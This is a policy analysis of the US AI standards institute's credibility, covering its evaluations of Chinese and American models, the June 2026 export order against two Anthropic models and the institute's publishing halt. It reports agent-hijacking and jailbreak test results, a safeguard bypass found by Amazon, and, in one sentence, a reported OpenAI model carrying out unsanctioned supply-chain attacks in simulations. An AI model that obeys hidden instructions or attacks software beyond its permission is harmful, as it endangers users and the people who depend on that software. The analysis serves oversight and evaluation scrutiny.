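In the worked example, the institute is reluctant to call a pause because a pause is assumed to hurt American companies. But the institute can't compel anyone to stop training. If its staff expected American companies to keep training quietly while foreign ones obeyed, they would have little reason to avoid a needless call, since it would help American industry. The rate of false calls could then be nearer 8% than 1%.

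Kydd contrasted cheap talk, in which the speaker gives up nothing, with costly signals. Mobilizing an army is a costly signal because it raises the risk of war and so shows a willingness to fight. An unenforced pause call is close to cheap talk. It would become a costly signal if American companies visibly lost something by it, for example by withdrawing a model that was already earning money.

Even an audience that believed in the danger might not stop. A Chinese developer could accept the 82% figure and still expect its American competitors to cheat. In the nerve agent case, belief might be enough, because releasing another such model would give poisoners one more source of help, whoever released it. But if the danger comes from the next, larger model, a developer that stops alone may only change who builds it first. A call would then have to convince each side that the other would stop.

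Kydd (2006), in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, found that a mediator can't build trust between two parties if it is biased toward one of them or cares only about getting them to cooperate. A credible mediator has to care about the issue, hold a moderate position on it and not be too averse to conflict. These results assume a single encounter and a mediator that doesn't value honesty for its own sake. An institute that expected to make many pause calls would also have a reputation to protect, because one false assurance about American compliance could lead others to disbelieve its next call.

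## How the institute has judged Chinese and American models

The US institute has yet to call a pause, so the best evidence of how it treats developers from different countries is its published evaluations. Bias could affect the testing itself, or officials' choices about which models to test and which results to release.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

President Trump's AI Action Plan told the institute, then called CAISI, to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. On September 30, 2025, it released an evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the staff compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). They used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), including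 public ones and private ones the institute had built with universities and other federal agencies.

The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. In scores CAISI listed that December, Opus 4 solved 66.7% of the tasks on CVE-Bench, a hacking test, and V3.1 solved 36.7%. The gap was much smaller on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, where they scored 90.2% and 89.0%. V3.1 also beat gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the comparison, on six of the eight benchmarks listed.

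One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance on 13 benchmarks, despite DeepSeek's reputation for cheap models. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* identified the American model as GPT-5-mini.

The staff also tested how easily an outsider could misuse the models. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent do what the attacker wants instead of its user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those built on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get past a model's refusals. When the staff used a common jailbreak, R1-0528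 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The staff used R1-0528, DeepSeek's best performer, to represent the company in both comparisons. However, the announcement gives only a ratio for hijacking. A twelvefold difference could mean 12% against 1%, or 60% against 5%, and a user would need very different precautions in each case.

In the political test, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the institute designed this test itself because no standard one exists. American companies have little reason to train models to repeat Beijing's claims, so their models were unlikely to do badly. A test that also covered Washington's claims would have shown whether each country's models favored their own government. The result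 may matter to someone choosing a chatbot, but it has little bearing on whether a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause.

In a statement that NIST included in the announcement, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But the institute had tested only one foreign company's models, so its results did not support a judgment about foreign AI in general. Axios reported that Representative Darin LaHood, a Republican, hoped the findings would win more support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

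NIST presented American models' higher scores on hacking tasks as an advantage. A body deciding whether to call a pause would have to treat those scores as a measure of danger. By that measure, GPT-5 and Opus 4 were more worrying than any DeepSeek model, although their better resistance to jailbreaks was a reason for less concern.

### Later evaluations of Chinese models

The institute's announcements became more restrained after that. Their titles simply named the model, and they no longer carried quotes from Lutnick. The tests also varied from one evaluation to the next:

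| Models and date of publication | Abilities tested | Hijacking or safeguards | Political narratives | Cost | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (September 2025) | Several fields | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) | Several fields | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | Several fields | No | No | Yes | No |
| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | Several fields | Yes | No | No | No |
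| Kimi K3, with the UK institute (July 2026) | Hacking only | Hacking only | No | No | No |

Kimi K2 Thinking came from another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though behind the leading American ones. On one mathematics benchmark it had the highest score of the seven models listed, 93.1% to GPT-5's 91.8%. The institute called Kimi "only a modest improvement" on V3.1. That was fair for Cybench, a hacking test on which both models solved 40% of the tasks, but less so for CVE-Bench, where Kimi solved 50.5% to V3.1's 36.7%. On the political test, Kimi went along with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and hardly any in Spanish or Arabic.

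With V4 Pro, the institute and DeepSeek disagreed about how far behind the model was. DeepSeek's own results put it level with American models that were about two months old. CAISI put it about eight months behind, using a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. The method treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as a question with difficulty δ:

chance of solving the task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

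The staff found the values of θ and δ that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. They then rescaled ability so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task where V4 Pro has a 50% chance, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

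The gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 varied widely by benchmark, which a single ability score doesn't show. On three mathematics benchmarks, V4 Pro was at most three percentage points behind. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, it scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. The institute weighted its five subject areas equally, and the lag would probably have been shorter if it had given mathematics more weight.

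The staff did take steps to avoid choosing tests that would produce a particular result. They committed to the benchmarks in advance and included two with tasks that developers could not easily have trained on. They also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. The year before, they had found V3.1 more expensive than a comparable American model.

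The most favorable verdict went to GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called it "probably the most capable open-weight AI model when it was released". CAISI rated its overall ability as similar to GPT-5.2's and its hacking ability as similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Those models were six and four months older, respectively. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with Z.ai's recommended settings, and reproduced some of the company's published scores to check the setup. The mathematics tests used Z.ai's own prompt, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

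The institute called GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security "mixed". None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the model. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did.

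A weakness of the safeguards comparison is that it set complete services against a model alone. The staff tested the American models as the public gets them, including any separate filters the companies had added. They tested GLM-5.2 without such filters because someone who downloads it would have none. That is realistic for a criminal who runs the model on a server, but the institute acknowledged that tests through Z.ai's own service might have given different results.

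All the American models in the safeguard tests were also closed, meaning their developers keep the weights private. Nobody can tell from the results how much of the difference comes from the developer's country and how much from the way it releases its models. Testing an American open-weight model would have helped separate the two.

### Whether praise for a Chinese model disproves bias

CAISI (2026) called GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, the best of its kind, and put that verdict at the top of its public summary. The institute also reported that another Chinese model was cheaper than its American equivalent. These findings are good evidence against the crude charge that the staff adjust their results to flatter American companies.

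It is weaker evidence that the competitiveness mandate has no influence. An official who wants American companies to win can cite a rival's strength as well as its weakness. In 2025, DeepSeek's weaknesses were a reason not to rely on foreign AI. In 2026, GLM-5.2's strength and patchy safeguards could be a reason to restrict it or to spend more on American open-weight models.

The hijacking result is better evidence that the institute is fair, because reporting that none of 31 attacks succeeded helps Z.ai sell its model and gives nobody a reason to restrict it. A published finding that an American company should hold back a model would be even stronger evidence, but NIST's list of the institute's publications doesn't include one.

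### Results from other testers

Other testers mostly agree with the institute about how good Chinese models are at hacking. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The US institute estimated a four-month lag for GLM-5.2, which falls within that range.

The two institutes also jointly tested Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published in July 2026, reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known flaw into an attack, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target. The American models did so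 in an average of 20 of 41 tasks.

The institutes did not name those American models. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that they averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3. In the GLM-5.2 report, published six days earlier, the highest score on the same benchmark was 57.2%, for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2's score rose only from 21% to 24% between the two reports, so a change of method probably doesn't explain the difference. The unnamed models were probably better at building attacks than any American model in the earlier report, and people worried about American AI would want to know which models they were.

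Private security companies rated GLM-5.2 more highly than the institute did. The security company Semgrep found that it outperformed Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in some benchmark tests, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026). The institute had found the reverse on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%. Both results could be right, because the researchers praised GLM-5.2 for finding bugs, which is a different skill from building attacks with them. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as rivaling Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in its abilities as an agent, at roughly half the running cost.

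Several organizations have tested its successor, GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026. The US institute judged it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's strongest result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported that Japan's AI Safety Institute found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code.

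Anthropic's researchers also ran tests, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so this result would deserve some suspicion on its own. Testers in Britain and Japan have no such commercial stake, and their results make it unlikely that the US institute distorts its measurements of hacking ability. Those results are not evidence that its political test or its cost comparisons are sound.

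### What the institute publishes about American models

The institute treats American and Chinese companies differently mainly in what it publishes about them. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), a notice about two American developers, came out five days before the DeepSeek announcement. Its headline is about working together, while the headline on DeepSeek's flaws was about "shortcomings and risks". The institute and its British counterpart had found security problems in both American companies' systems. The notice doesn't describe the problems or give failure rates, and it refers readers to the companies' own blog posts about the improvements they had made.

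Some of this discretion is justified, because publishing a flaw before the company has fixed it helps attackers and would make companies less willing to give the institute early access. But these reasons justify withholding the results only until the company has fixed the flaw.

The institute was similarly discreet about a public hacking competition that it helped analyze. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 frontier models and succeeded at least once against every model. Some models were much easier to hijack than others, but the institute's blog post doesn't identify them. It singles out only DeepSeek as vulnerable, in a reminder of the 2025 evaluation.

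The institute used to be more open about American models. In late 2024, under its original name, it and the British institute jointly evaluated OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. AISI lists both evaluations. Since the institute was renamed in June 2025, every evaluation of a particular company's models on NIST's list has been of a Chinese company's. This pattern began well before the halt to the institute's research publications that ABC News reported in November 2026.

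The staff may have had little say in this, because the AI Action Plan directs them to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. Open-weight models are also easier to write about, since anyone can test them without the developer's permission, whereas the institute depends on American companies' goodwill for early access to their models.

Britain's institute depends on voluntary cooperation from some of the same companies and still publishes results that name their models, including evaluations of the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. "GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations", a post it published in September 2026, describes an OpenAI model that attacked software other people rely on without permission. Unless the American agreements are much stricter than the British ones, the US institute could publish more than it does.

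American companies also have more say in how the public learns about their results. OpenAI and Anthropic worked with the testers and then described the outcome in their own words. The GLM-5.2 report quotes Z.ai's claim that the model's coding ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, then disputes it because GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on one of the institute's own software tests. That test is private, which stops developers from training on the answers but also stops Z.ai from checking the result. NIST's announcements about DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai include no replies from the companies.

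Some Chinese commentators see political motives in American evaluations of this kind. 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, introduces a translated report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The think tank wanted the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese model release. The Chinese editors called the report a product of "confrontational" thinking and argued that it ultimately used security threats to lobby for the suppression of China. They were criticizing the think tank, not the institute, and their introduction did not dispute any particular measurement. More accurate testing of Chinese models would not answer their complaint, which was about American motives.

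## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026, the Commerce Department, the institute's parent department, barred foreigners from using the newest models from Anthropic, an American company. Anthropic responded by shutting the models down for everyone. The institute, then called CAISI, helped end the dispute, but there is little evidence that it had much say in starting it.

### From release to shutdown

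On June 9, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organizations that wanted to find flaws in important software before attackers did. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public. Its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen each conversation and pass risky requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to an older, less capable model.

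According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an outside bug bounty had run for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, which would let a user interact with the model as if it had no safeguards. But Britain's AISI had made progress toward one in a brief trial, and Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely.

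Two people close to Anthropic said the government knew that the release was coming. One said that the company had given notice several times and that officials had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The other told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was also testing Fable 5, and its researchers found a way past some of the safeguards. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the problem to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy stressed he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of Anthropic's competitors.

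At 1 p.m. the next day, officials called Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, but it didn't. At 5:21 p.m., a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationalities, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models down worldwide. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick the letter would have this effect, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

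Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, which the department sends privately to tell a company that it needs a license for certain exports. He relied on a 2018 law on emerging technologies and a rule about exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. US export rules can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which is why the letter covered Anthropic's foreign staff in the US.

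The legal basis for this is doubtful. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the department had consistently held that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

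### The return of the models

Anthropic sent senior engineers to Washington that weekend. In a letter of June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5, as well as foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30, he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

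By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but it also interrupts more harmless coding work than the old one did.

In the June 30 letter, Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to "adhere to its commitments". The law firm Spencer Fane pointed out that the specific terms of those commitments have not been disclosed. Anthropic has described its plans only in general terms, promising government testers more early access to its strongest models and "a significant compute allocation" for the government's testing and research. An institute with such a small budget could use the computing power, but it would be accepting help from a company whose models it judges.

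### What the institute did

The most direct evidence of the institute's role is a sentence in Anthropic's June 30 announcement. The company wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong".

Anthropic stood to benefit from publishing that verdict, and it gave no figures or methods to support it. The company probably did not invent the test, since it had just spent two weeks negotiating with CAISI's parent department, which could have contradicted it. But the wording is Anthropic's, and CAISI's researchers may have put the verdict more cautiously.

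A US official gave Axios a less flattering account. The official said Anthropic wanted to show that it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the National Security Agency judged its first changes inadequate, and more fixes followed. The heads of several agencies then gradually approved the result.

Both accounts could be true, because the testers may have thought the safeguards very strong overall and still wanted this gap closed. But they suggest different things about the institute. If its staff already admired the safeguards in place on June 12, the department's order was stricter than its own testers' view seemed to require. If the staff insisted on further fixes, they helped keep a leading American product off the market for longer, which people who distrust the institute because of its competitiveness mandate would not expect.

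A published evaluation of Fable 5 could settle the question, but NIST doesn't list one. In early June, administration officials reportedly told the institute to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The institute still published reports on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in July.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, came closer than any other official has to crediting the institute with the original order when he testified before a House committee in July. He said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model, not on a phone call. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that work was done elsewhere in the department and named CAISI, S&P Global (2026) reported. His answer indicates where the department's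 testers work, but not whether they recommended the order.

Other reporting suggests the institute had little influence on the order. It was "only peripherally involved", according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Its head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, and his staff seem to have tested it days before the shutdown. Fall became more visible once the talks began. While Lutnick discussed access to American models with other governments at the G7 summit in France, Fall held technical meetings in Washington, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

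Members of Congress had trouble finding out who had done what. On June 18, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick questions, published as the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked who had prepared the technical evaluations behind the order and whether the department had judged all models by the same standard. In August, senators were still asking, in the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), which agencies and officials evaluate models' risks and decide on their release.

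### How the order differed from a pause call

A pause call from the institute would be public but unenforceable. Lutnick's letter, by contrast, threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", but the government published neither the order nor its reasons when the order took effect, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) pointed out.

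In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern. Reuters obtained a copy and reported that Lutnick had cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The reported explanation doesn't include any test results.

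The letter also set no public condition for lifting the order. The House members asked what criteria Lutnick would use and who in the administration would decide. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic met a fixed standard on June 30 or officials had simply become satisfied.

The order also didn't restrict training, so Anthropic could have started training a larger model that same evening. Restricting models just before release doesn't slow development at the frontier, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argued. Losing access probably disrupted some of the company's research, but only as a side effect. Stopping access makes sense if the danger is that criminals or foreign spies will use a finished model, but it doesn't address dangers that would come from the next model.

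Only Anthropic received such a letter. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. The official added that any model at that level would have to go through the administration. This could have been a general rule with only one company above the threshold, but the government had not published a way to measure the threshold, so Anthropic's competitors could not tell how close they were to it.

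Restricting access by nationality is the part of the order least suited to the supposed danger. Under the letter, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5, but a British hospital's security staff could not. In the nerve agent case, the same rule would block only foreign poisoners, leaving American ones with access.

The department may have used export law partly because it was the quickest tool available. The law let it act against foreign users, and Lutnick could expect this to take the models offline for everyone. The letter's wording is therefore weak evidence that he wanted to reserve the models for Americans.

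### Whether security explains the order

The administration had good reasons to avoid issuing the order, which suggests a real security concern. Anthropic had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and was preparing to go public. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) noted that the administration had promised to keep America ahead in AI, and that Trump's order on AI security, signed ten days before the letter, explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. A White House official said that innovation was the administration's top priority "but our hands were tied", according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

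On this reading, the order was something like a decision against the government's own interest, and it shows that the government will restrain a leading American company when it sees a threat. The Center for AI Safety suggested that a government willing to block models for their hacking abilities could also prohibit other hazardous activities, such as fully automating AI development.

Some officials had also been worried before Amazon raised the alarm. A few weeks earlier, the administration had learned that a foreign telecommunications company it suspected of ties to China had access to an earlier Mythos model, and had threatened Anthropic with export controls. Anthropic quickly cut off that access when asked, according to a source close to the lab. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera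 and Nolan cite. Lutnick's stated concern about foreign military intelligence fits this earlier dispute at least as well as it fits the jailbreak.

The published evidence on the jailbreak favors Anthropic, although much of it comes from Anthropic. The company reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's tests. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. If a Chinese model could already do this, keeping Fable 5 away from Chinese spies would not have denied them that ability.

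Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. According to a newspaper report relayed by IAPP, some of the officials involved also came to regard the document that had prompted the alarm as misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities.

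Officials described a much more serious flaw. They said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model, Mythos 5, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. If they were right, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is irrelevant, because those models could not match an unlocked Mythos 5. The two sides disagree about what the technique could unlock beyond the few examples in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and the government has published no evidence that it did.

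Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. The argument is somewhat persuasive, because the order either applied a standard that no developer could meet or was based partly on something other than the jailbreak.

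Officials' explanations suggest that Anthropic's attitude contributed to the order. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had taken the problem seriously and moved to fix it or pause access, "this would have never happened". Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that David Sacks, a Trump adviser, had publicly said Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak. People close to Anthropic replied that the first call had included no details and that the company had never refused.

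A regulator may reasonably treat a company that ignores a warning more harshly than one that acts on it. But 90 minutes is very little time to judge a company's willingness to cooperate, especially if officials had not told it what was wrong. A company on better terms with the White House might have got a longer deadline for the same flaw.

Anthropic was on bad terms with the White House. Earlier in the year, it had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The administration responded by labeling it a "supply chain risk", a designation no American company had received before. Trump had called it an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company", according to Fortune (2026). After the shutdown, an administration official who felt Anthropic had wasted a second chance told Axios, "They screwed us." Sacks and a White House official both denied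 that the order had anything to do with the military dispute.

The government's treatment of OpenAI is the best evidence that the order was more than a vendetta against Anthropic. In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of trusted partners. Officials who merely wanted to punish Anthropic had no reason to hold back its main American competitor. Still, OpenAI got a request and daily technical discussions, while Anthropic got an ultimatum and a threat of prosecution. Most likely, officials had a genuine security concern, and their hostility to Anthropic made their response harsher. Anyone who gives the hostility more weight will discount the next order, as the audience in the earlier worked example discounted calls from an institute with ulterior motives.

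*Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reported that Kessler told Congress the restrictions were a step toward objective standards for reviewing frontier models across the government. At the same hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policy increasingly came through private letters to individual companies instead of transparent rules for everyone. Both could be right, but in June the government was using letters because it did not yet have the standards.

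### Reactions abroad

European governments paid more attention to who could use American AI than to Anthropic's quarrel with the White House. After weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, but the EU lost that access within days. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and called the episode another reason for Europe to strengthen its technological sovereignty, according to The Decoder. *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI* (Newman, 2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commission's digital chief, said Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk.

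Despite their political differences, Gabriel Attal, a centrist candidate for the French presidency, and the nationalists Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders all added to calls for Europe to control its own AI, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described the order as another step toward making it normal for countries to cut off foreigners' access to their services.

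The partial restoration gives this suspicion more support than the original letter does. By June 26, the department could choose who used Mythos 5, and everyone it chose was American, as Chatham House noted. If officials feared only hostile intelligence services, they could also have approved some allied agencies and infrastructure companies. When Lutnick lifted the order, he wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. He may have meant only security, but the phrase could also cover commercial advantage.

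The evidence that the government deliberately sought an American monopoly is still weak. Lutnick spent part of the G7 summit discussing wider access for other countries, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again within three weeks, though on June 30 Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to foreign partners.

The order also applied to foreign testers, including the staff of Britain's AISI, who had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Few people outside the United States were better placed to judge whether the jailbreak was as dangerous as American officials believed, but they would have needed a license from the Commerce Department to check.

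## Who directs the institute and what outsiders can check

Two months after the June order, members of Congress were still asking which officials had judged the risk. Outsiders would have the same trouble tracing a pause call, because several officials stand between the institute's testers and the public, and the people in those posts kept changing in 2026.

### The path of a finding

In the nerve agent case, the testers would report to the institute's director, who answers to the director of NIST. The NIST director answers to the commerce secretary. Any of the three could ask for more tests, soften the summary or hold back the report. Since about April 2026, two White House officials have reportedly helped manage the institute, which would let them do the same.

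A CAISI report can still change after testing ends. Its report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 is dated July 8 but gives Z.ai's market value as of July 17, the day NIST released the report, so someone edited it between those dates. Updating a market value is harmless, and there is no sign that anyone changed the scores, but officials had time to read the draft and ask for changes.

Findings can also reach the public through the developers, which publish "system cards" describing how their new models did in tests. Transformer noted in July that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by Britain's AISI and none found by the US institute. Readers can't tell from the cards whether the US testers found nothing new or the companies left their findings out.

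### Two departures in three months

In April, the administration chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the institute. He started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's anonymous sources said officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic. The trade publication MeriTalk, also relying on the Post, reported that the White House had only just realized he had worked there.

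The Commerce Department gave a blander account. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department picked someone else, and that an official thanked him for his willingness to serve. The two accounts differ on who made the decision and whether Burns had begun the job. In either case, he lost the job too early to have made a finding that upset anyone.

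Burns had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but the concern in the Post's account was about Anthropic, which was fighting the administration. If that account is right, officials were screening for political standing more than for conflicts of interest. A conflict of interest would be a legitimate reason to keep a former Anthropic employee from judging the company's models.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. Fall resigned on or shortly before July 20, after about three months. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported his departure, citing two unnamed sources, and a Commerce spokesperson confirmed that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would also be the institute's acting head. Nobody gave a reason for the resignation, according to *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026). Fall left three weeks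 after Commerce lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, but no evidence connects the two events.

The institute still had no permanent head in November. Because Raman holds both jobs, nobody senior is responsible for the institute alone. The last two directors served only briefly, and any future director who wants to announce an unwelcome finding will know that.

### The halt in publishing

On May 5, the Commerce Department announced agreements for the institute to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the agreements as a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first. Later that month, the department removed the section of its website about the agreements and gave no explanation. The agreements may well have continued, but outsiders could no longer read the department's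 description of them.

The larger change was reported on June 9, when the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, wrote that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out Trump's new order on AI security. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the report. One of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who works in the White House. CAISI was to continue testing and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, replied only that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

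Yet NIST published the GLM-5.2 assessment on July 17, and the joint report on Kimi K3 followed within a week. The institute's verdict on GLM-5.3, a model from August, also became public. So either the reported halt was narrower than it sounded, or officials made exceptions.

The halt may have covered only American models. That fits the July reports, but CAISI had not published an evaluation of a particular American company's model since it was renamed in 2025, so such a halt would have stopped little unless the staff were about to start. Or the halt may have been temporary and had already ended. But the order's deadline for setting up the new testing process was August 1, two weeks after the GLM-5.2 report came out, and in November an Associated Press report carried by ABC News still described the institute as having stopped publishing.

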